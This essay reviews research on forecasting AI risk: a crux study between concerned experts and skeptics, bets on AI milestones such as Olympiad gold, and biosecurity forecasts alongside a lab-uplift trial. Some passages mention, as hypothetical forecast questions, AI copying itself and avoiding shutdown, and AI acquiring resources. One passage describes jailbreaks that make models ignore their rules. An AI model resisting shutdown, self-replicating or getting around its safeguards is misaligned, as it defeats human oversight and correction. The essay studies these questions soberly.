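A METR finding also leaves room for argument, even though the question has a deadline and a named evaluator. The evaluator decides what counts as "effective". If several evaluators disagree, a panel tries to work out what most of them believe. One skeptic objected that models might have all three abilities only in a weak, "Yes, but only barely" form. Another suspected that safety organizations have an incentive to find what they are looking for. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary was confused about what some of the conditions meant. The reader thought that, on one interpretation, a model that needs specialized hardware would have to do the work of a team of engineers. An alarming incident would not settle the question by itself, because an evaluator would still have to conclude that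 models have all three abilities.

### Popular questions that mattered little

Six questions had no value for the median person on either side. They include whether the American economy will grow by 4% a year, whether AI will write academic reviews and hit apps on its own, whether AI will divide Democrats from Republicans, and whether the US government will require testing before release. The median concerned participant gave the testing requirement an 80% chance and the median skeptic gave it 10%, but neither thought the answer would tell them anything about catastrophe.

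Questions sometimes failed because of their wording. Both sides considered instrumental convergence important. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. But when participants were asked whether researchers would publish four examples of it, one concerned participant replied that it was easy to demonstrate. Another called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" because the outcome depended entirely on who judged the examples.

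People might agree that an economic boom had happened and still end up disagreeing more about AI risk. One of the four longer-term questions was whether world output will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned gave this a chance of between 15% and 75%, and the skeptics between 0.1% and 11.2%. For the concerned, the question was more informative than any about 2030. Yet across both groups, ten people would become more worried if such growth happened, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their view. Vincent, one of the concerned, would put the risk at 60%, since an AI that useful would probably also be powerful enough to do great harm. Stella, also one of the concerned, would lower her estimate to 1%, partly because the question counted only output from AI under human control.

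People often call an event a crux when it would shock them, even if they don't expect it to happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. For skeptics, the biggest was a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, would kill at least 100,000 or do at least $10 billion. The median skeptic's forecast would then rise to 1.3%, thirteen times the original, but the median skeptic gave the disasters only about a 0.2% chance, so the question had almost no value of information (VOI). Red flags don't help predict how opinion will change, but they are still worth writing down because, if the disasters did happen, nobody could claim that skeptics had always expected them.

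Other events, called green flags, would be very reassuring. If experts chosen by the concerned side agreed on a solution in principle to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs.

### Each side waits for its own experts

The questions that would teach the concerned most were mainly about alignment, while skeptics cared more about whether AI would seek power and whether anyone would have a weapon capable of killing everybody. These are the median forecasts for some of the leading questions:

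| Question for 2030 | Concerned, if yes / if no | Skeptics, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Have three of five named alignment researchers halved their forecasts of catastrophe? | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Does the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk at 5% or more? | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Have two major powers been formally at war for a year? | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
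| Do top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause human extinction to exist by 2100? | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Has METR or a similar group found that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |

The best question about 2030 for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Asking this about superforecasters was worth 1.15% of a perfect crux to the median skeptic. Asking it about alignment researchers was worth 2.43% to the median concerned participant but nothing to the median skeptic. One skeptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their arguments had not already convinced him, a later change of mind among them might not either.

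The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. Riley, who is concerned, starts at 30% and would go to 15% if the researchers halved their forecasts and to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would not move either way. Claire thinks there is a 1% chance that the researchers will change their minds, and Riley thinks there is a 20% chance. A compromise between those probabilities gives most of the weight to the answer that makes Riley more worried, so the gap between Riley and Claire should grow from 30 percentage points to about 33.

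Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were treating a change of view among people they trust as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, rather than promising to copy their friends. That is reasonable for one person, but it makes a poor public commitment. If every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to change their view, someone still has to change first in response to events. The other side also has no reason to accept the superforecasters' verdict.

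### Four explanations for the disagreement

The study considers four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides may not understand each other, may expect different things by 2030, may expect different things later, or may disagree about matters well beyond AI.

After the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander and others suggested that many of the forecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for concern. The new study was a better test of this, and in a final survey each side could mostly list the other's best arguments. The concerned knew that skeptics saw extinction as requiring many unlikely steps, and skeptics knew that the concerned saw alignment as unsolved and companies as reckless. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics had left out the concerned side's own first argument, that *survival*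 requires many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. In the body of the report, Rosenberg and colleagues say they have moderate evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain the disagreement, but in the conclusion they call this evidence strong. "Moderate" seems right, since a person can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it persuasive.

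If these questions are a fair sample, different expectations about 2030 explain little of the disagreement about AI risk. This is partly mathematical, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change their estimate by much. But a single question can remove much of a large disagreement when two people agree about what an event would mean and disagree strongly about whether it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that no single question is likely to help much when people disagree a lot, because otherwise they would already disagree less, but this doesn't follow. In their own example, Alice and Bob are 59 points apart, and one question removes 40% of their disagreement on average. The participants did not find such a question, and the study did not examine how they would react if several surprising things happened together.

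Expectations about the longer term explain more of the disagreement. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned expected this in 2045, and skeptics in 2450. Skeptics thought that robots would lag behind, that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone. Their median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% among the concerned.

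A participant suggested asking about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The study counted extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10:

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

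These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The last row is the study's strongest sign of agreement, with the concerned seeing a 40% chance of disaster and the skeptics 30%. It shows that many of the skeptics were not complacent, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the two sides reach similar totals while expecting disaster in different centuries, and nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023.

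Some of the skeptics' other answers also look odd given the table. If they think the danger is real but centuries away, evidence that AI is progressing much faster than expected should raise their forecast for this century. Yet the median skeptic would not change their forecast if an AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code by 2030. They may have considered this too small a step to matter, since they would triple their forecast, to 0.3%, if the computing power needed for leading results in a major field of AI fell a hundredfold within a month.

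The last explanation is that the two sides reason differently in general. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely happen. The concerned compared AI to the arrival of humans, which was bad for many large animals, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but skeptics applied this to the claim that humanity would die out, and the concerned to the claim that it would survive alongside something smarter.

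This fits what the participants wrote, but the study can't confirm it because it covered only AI. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only about AI, which would be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it at length, however they usually reason. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether the same difference would appear in other debates.

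Outside evidence partly supports the last two explanations. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do now. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, but perhaps not by 2030.

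### How far to trust the numbers

With only 11 people on each side, different participants might have changed the rankings. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the same people, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again. The concerned group's top few questions held up well. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question in about three quarters of the draws, and much of the order lower down was noise.

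The selection of participants is a more serious problem. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and its skeptics had already taken part in one tournament about these risks and given forecasts below 1%. A study of people with more moderate views might have found more movement. Rosenberg and colleagues had a fair reason for the design, since they wanted a small group who would put in many hours, but their results describe two unusual groups, not experts in general.

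The study also never asked what people would think if the answer to a crux was no. It calculated this from their other answers:

P(U if not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The formula is correct, but it can magnify small errors. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, gives a crux an 80% chance of resolving yes, and would move to 12% if it did. The formula implies 2% after a no. An answer of 11% instead of 12% would imply 6%. The convergence on the METR question comes mostly from forecasts calculated in this way. When people gave impossible combinations, the researchers asked them to revise their answers. They dropped 13 of the 647 sets of answers. Six were still impossible or had not been revised, and seven implied complete certainty after a no. The small number of impossible sets is reassuring, but consistent answers can still be careless.

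Some forecasts changed a lot when people thought for longer. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast to 37% if the escalating disasters happened. After an hour, on the same question with a few clarifications, the figure was 17%, so the disasters would have lowered the forecast instead of raising it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

The wording could also be read in different ways. If someone asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned person may picture it defying a government, while a skeptic pictures a technicality. They would then give different answers even if they would react the same way to the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues accept this criticism, which came from a reader of their draft, and say better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

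The study itself provides the best evidence on whether people will change their forecasts as they said they would. The concerned often expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts. Yet within two months, three of them had lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent. This small test suggests that people may be poor at predicting what will change their minds, even when they are trying to be honest.

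### A first result

Most of the questions run until 2030, but one already appears to have been answered. Participants had to say whether an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. An AI counts as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it, as judged by a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy.

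The median skeptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%, so the skeptics forecast AI progress better on this question. Neither side thought it would matter much. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if an AI solved such a problem and about 24% if none did, so the proof should have slightly reduced their concern. Among skeptics the two figures were 0.12% and 0.10%, and the question had no value for the median skeptic.

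These guesses are on record, but participants made them in ten minutes, and other news since 2023 could outweigh them. Yudkowsky, who was not one of the named alignment researchers, treats the proof as a warning sign, but the typical concerned participant had not expected to see it that way. Most of the skeptics said they would give it little weight, so a skeptic who does so now is consistent with that prediction.

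## Forecasts and bets on AI milestones

Superforecasters, who made up most of the skeptics in the 2023 study, had done badly at forecasting a more modest mathematical milestone. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high school students. That earned 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and 89 experts had given it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

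People closer to the work were surprised too. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI effort, on a forecast his doctoral adviser asked him to make in 2021. Wei predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems easier than the IMO's, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. The post also reports that the median forecast for the first AI gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024.

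### What Christiano and Yudkowsky had staked on it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thinks the decisive advance could be abrupt. In late 2021 they had trouble finding predictions that would tell their views apart. Yudkowsky suggested betting on whether the world economy would double within four years at some point before the world ends. He thought this was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, but he could hardly win the bet until the end of the world was close. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

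Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. Since a current forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later ones, four years without a gold should have lowered the two numbers only to about 24% and 28%. He said he would change these probabilities less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, and not at all if it won silver or bronze.

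He proposed to score the bet by how much probability each of them had put on the outcome. Because Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, a gold would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's. Without a gold, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of only 92/84, about 1.1. A commenter objected that this gave far too much weight to two forecasts that neither man had spent long on, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

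The one real ambiguity in the terms was the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano meant a system built before the contest. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* when he would concede. The system had to exist before July 15, finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours, and get enough of them fully right, without partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, but it could grade its own answers if the grades looked defensible. Christiano wrote "I don't love it but it's not crazy" about the possibility of Yudkowsky claiming victory on a later attempt at the same problems.

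These rules turned out to be useful because the Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medalists to mark its answers. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the conditions, such as how much computing time a system gets and whether someone picks its best answer. He declined to comment on any company's score unless the company had disclosed its methods before the contest. Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market resolved to yes.

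Christiano lost the bet, but he was right about the hardest problem, the sixth, which the models failed to solve. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal came down to luck. The research group found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder. More than 15% of the human contestants solved problem 3, a larger share than in any of the previous ten years. Christiano had said before the contest that the types of problem he thought AI could solve would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years, and that he would update his views less in this case. He can therefore do so without changing his standard after the fact. However, he had been more worried about a traditional theorem prover, and the winners were language models writing proofs in ordinary prose.

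Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought gold unlikely. Two months later he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued the thesis he had defended for years. The bet was unlikely to change his view, since Christiano had warned in 2022 that it tested an intuition about a field Christiano had never worked in and did not bear much on "deep facts about intelligence". By the time the result came in, one commenter under Christiano's post had lost track of the underlying disagreement.

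Small bets can also show who expected a result before it happened. Under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a commenter wrote that the result "was obviously going to happen". Another pointed out that the prediction market had stood at around 40% shortly before. The first commenter had bought "yes" shares at about 20%.

### Accurate forecasts and beliefs about risk

The institute has now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and four of those were about AI benchmarks. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened:

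| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four pieces of evidence favor the experts' expectations about AI over the superforecasters'. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the pieces were independent, but it is much smaller because the rapid improvement of language models caused all four.

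Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may simply have expected more progress from technology in general, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than they would have by predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

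The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their forecasts of any existential risk, including the risk from AI. Skeptics therefore can't cite the superforecasters' general record as a reason to believe them about extinction, and the concerned can't claim that events so far have vindicated their side. But this is a weak test of judgment about AI, because someone could score well by being right about other topics, such as carbon capture. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

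### Why a surprise about ability may not change a view about danger

A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgments:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if very capable AI)

Progress on mathematics mainly affects the first factor, which both sides in the 2023 study already put at about 90% by 2100. Becoming certain of it would multiply a forecast of catastrophe by 1/0.9, raising the median skeptic's from 0.12% to 0.13% and the median concerned participant's from 20% to about 22%. The arithmetic is rough because these medians come from different questions, but it shows why even a large surprise about ability could change both sides' forecasts very little.

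To get further, someone has to connect ability to the second factor. Christiano did this when he linked the Olympiad to a hard takeoff, since a sudden jump would leave people less time to notice and correct a dangerous system. AI's arrival date can also matter if safety research would have been ready by 2090 but won't be by 2030. Someone who thinks AI will have no motive to harm us, however capable it is, can accept both points without changing their mind about the danger.

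People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good:

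| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters underestimated some changes and overestimated others. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. One explanation is that a person can predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AI to take decades to transform the world.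 Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil of Mechanize as an example.

### Did the forecasters move?

Comparing groups surveyed in different years can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the people may differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this by putting some questions to the same people again. In the summer of 2025 it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, and the rise of humans is a 10. The panel answered again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average expected level:

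| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most, and the gap between them and the experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often considered the level of credit cards likeliest, and by 2026 they most often chose the level of electricity. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

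On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. They expect that by 2028 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate, and both groups predicted about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

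Some skeptics like those in the tournament therefore did respond to evidence, at least about how much AI will matter. Silver's scale measures the size of an effect, not whether it is good. On the panel, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

### Alexander's bet on pictures

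In June 2022, AI image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but would put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked to put it on the fox. Scott Alexander expected this to improve within months. A reader, Vitor, replied that a real solution seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence. They bet $100, and Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. A model would make ten images for each of five prompts, one of which asked for a stained glass scene of a raven holding a key while perched on a woman's shoulder in a library. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

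Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, having counted the cat, llama and basketball pictures as correct. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labeling company, had his staff check. They accepted only the cat, because the llama's bell was not clearly a bell and the red basketball looked orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024 Chen's team checked newer models and accepted two of the five pictures, which angered traders on a prediction market who had put the chance of a win at 62%. In June 2025 a new version of ChatGPT got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won".

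Alexander had misjudged his own bet in his favor, and outsiders with no stake corrected him. He later agreed with them, because he thought the early successes were partly coincidence. But "correct in every particular" still needed interpretation at the end, when Gwern accepted a ball as red by allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

The terms were also so lenient that a model that usually failed would almost certainly have met them. A model that gets a scene right in only one image out of five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one of ten right, and about a 99% chance of doing so for at least three of five prompts. Vitor noticed soon after making the bet that counting only the best image made the terms too easy, but did not try to back out. The model that settled the bet did much better than the terms required, as it produced its images on the first try.

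Vitor had made a large claim about what AI would need to understand a sentence, but the bet tested only five sentences. He later described it as a playful way to make his intuitions more precise, which suggests that losing did not mean much to him. Marcus was not a party to the bet. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he granted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered the skill. He argued that companies could have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years, and within an hour he found half a dozen new ones that the same model got wrong. He had applied the same standard in June 2022, when he told Alexander that the general ability mattered, not particular prompts. Alexander himself reported that the model failed on a harder prompt involving a fox, a raven and a newspaper.

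Marcus also predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He didn't define "easy," but a fair standard, based on his own search, is six clear failures in an hour using unpublished prompts.

### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams in January 2023, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that no AI would earn A's on at least five of six of his exams by early 2029. In March 2023 Caplan tried GPT-4 on the same midterm and gave it an A.

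Caplan marked the exam himself, although he stood to lose. Exams suit this arrangement because a teacher already has a marking scheme and is used to applying it to strangers. Some readers suspected that GPT-4's training data had included the questions or his published answers. To check, Caplan gave GPT-4 a new exam, and it got another A.

He wrote on his blog that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that this was the wolf, and he expected to lose the bet years before its deadline. He had clearly changed his mind about what AI can do, but neither man took this progress as proof of danger. Barnett had expected fast progress all along, and he now argues against the case for doom.

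Caplan had already made a separate bet about danger. In 2017 he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Paying the pessimist first solves the problem that nobody could collect after a catastrophe, but it also makes the bet resemble a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation. A person might accept that rate without expecting the world to end, so the bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes.

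### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, about ten things AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. With a year to go, the list looks roughly like this:

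| Task | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters | Plausible for the plot; laughter is hard to test |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably yes |
| Write short biographies without obvious inventions | Probably yes, with access to sources |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Unclear; models have finished long games, but slowly |
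| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably yes, if the system checks its citations |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Yes for the length; "bug-free" is open to dispute |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Very nearly; AI has done this for some extremely long proofs |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost alone | No accepted example |
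| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost alone | No accepted example |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries almost alone | Disputed, because of the Riemann hypothesis |

Several of these entries depend on how often an AI must succeed. The terms require "reliable" work on some tasks but set no error rate, so it is unclear whether a system passes if it writes 99 sound briefs and invents a case in the hundredth. Human programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug either, so a strict panel could demand more of AI than of people.

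The last three tasks matter most because Brundage needs at least one of them to win, even if he gets the other seven. *Hurtling through 2026* offers related evidence on creative writing. Its author had set a high bar, requiring an AI to turn one paragraph of instructions into a text adventure or visual novel as good as a named favorite. Both AI models used to check the forecasts rated this as clearly not having happened yet.

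The Riemann proof is the best candidate for the eighth task. Few people would deny that the result is of Nobel caliber, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize. They could still dispute whether it is a scientific discovery, whether it shifts a paradigm, and how much help Claude had, since the task allows "little or no human involvement". Marcus and Snider already describe Alpöge's role differently, and Marcus's description favors his side of the bet, which is a good reason to leave the decision to the panel. Depending on how strict the panel is, it could already count as few as three or four tasks or as many as eight.

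The odds limit what the judges' decision can reveal about Marcus's views. Brundage risked ten times as much as he could win, so the bet made sense for him only if he was at least 91% confident that AI would do eight of the ten tasks. Marcus only needed to think the chance was lower than that, so he could have taken the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed.

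## Conditional forecasts of AI-assisted biological risk

People who bet on AI's abilities have seldom said what the outcome would mean for the danger. Biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent deliberate and accidental epidemics, have given numerical estimates. In two surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to estimate the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic, and what that risk would be if AI reached certain levels of ability. AI reached one of those levels within months of the first survey. The second survey accompanied a randomized trial, and the institute contacted most of the respondents again when the trial's results were in.

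### A threshold that AI crossed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The participants then re-estimated the risk in 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that tests in early 2026 had shown AI to have a particular ability. In the scenario where AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

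The test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and why an experiment might have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Most questions include images, and respondents must select every correct statement from a list. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model. The report treats the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to biological risk, not of whether someone could carry out an attack from start to finish.

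Most participants expected that AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, then compared AI with five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the top team.

The two estimates are consistent only if an expert gave a match by early 2026 at most a 20% chance (0.3% divided by 1.5%), which fits with expecting the match after 2030. Once the match happened, anyone with these estimates should have raised their forecast to about 1.5%, unless other news pointed to a lower risk. The institute does not appear to have surveyed the same 68 people again to check whether they did.

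The experts' forecasts imply that two safeguards together would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

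These answers don't fit well with the one about the virology test. The median expert gave a slightly lower risk for a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza than for one in which AI does well on a difficult test, though the first sounds far more dangerous. Medians from different questions can be out of order by chance, and an expert might have taken an early match on the test as a sign that AI would be much stronger still by 2028. But several other abilities also came out close to 1.5%, so the experts may have been reacting to the general idea of AI getting much better at biology rather than carefully estimating what this particular threshold meant.

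### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, directly tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Its trial measured uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves people's success at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers.

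The tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants were told what to achieve but not how. Before they started, Active Site preregistered the main outcome, which was how many participants would complete all three core tasks. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. Active Site loosened one criterion for success after the laboratory work had ended, but before the analysts knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the change to favor either result.

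Of the 76 people with only the internet, five completed the core tasks (6.6%). Of the 77 who also had AI, four did (5.2%).

So few participants succeeded that the trial gives only a rough estimate of AI's relative effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is more precise in percentage points, because even a doubling of the success rate would have meant only five more people succeeding. A standard calculation from the same counts rules out a gain of more than about seven points.

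Other measures suggest a small benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including two outside the core set. In the task of keeping cells alive over several generations, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated the typical improvement at 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

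The participants misjudged AI too. Between weeks two and eight, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What forecasters expected of the trial

Before anyone knew the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians (the biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups):

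| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the true success rate with AI were 27%, seeing only four successes among 77 people would be almost impossible. The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. Parry and colleagues call these differences noisy because each group was small, but the order held in more than three quarters of their resampled datasets.

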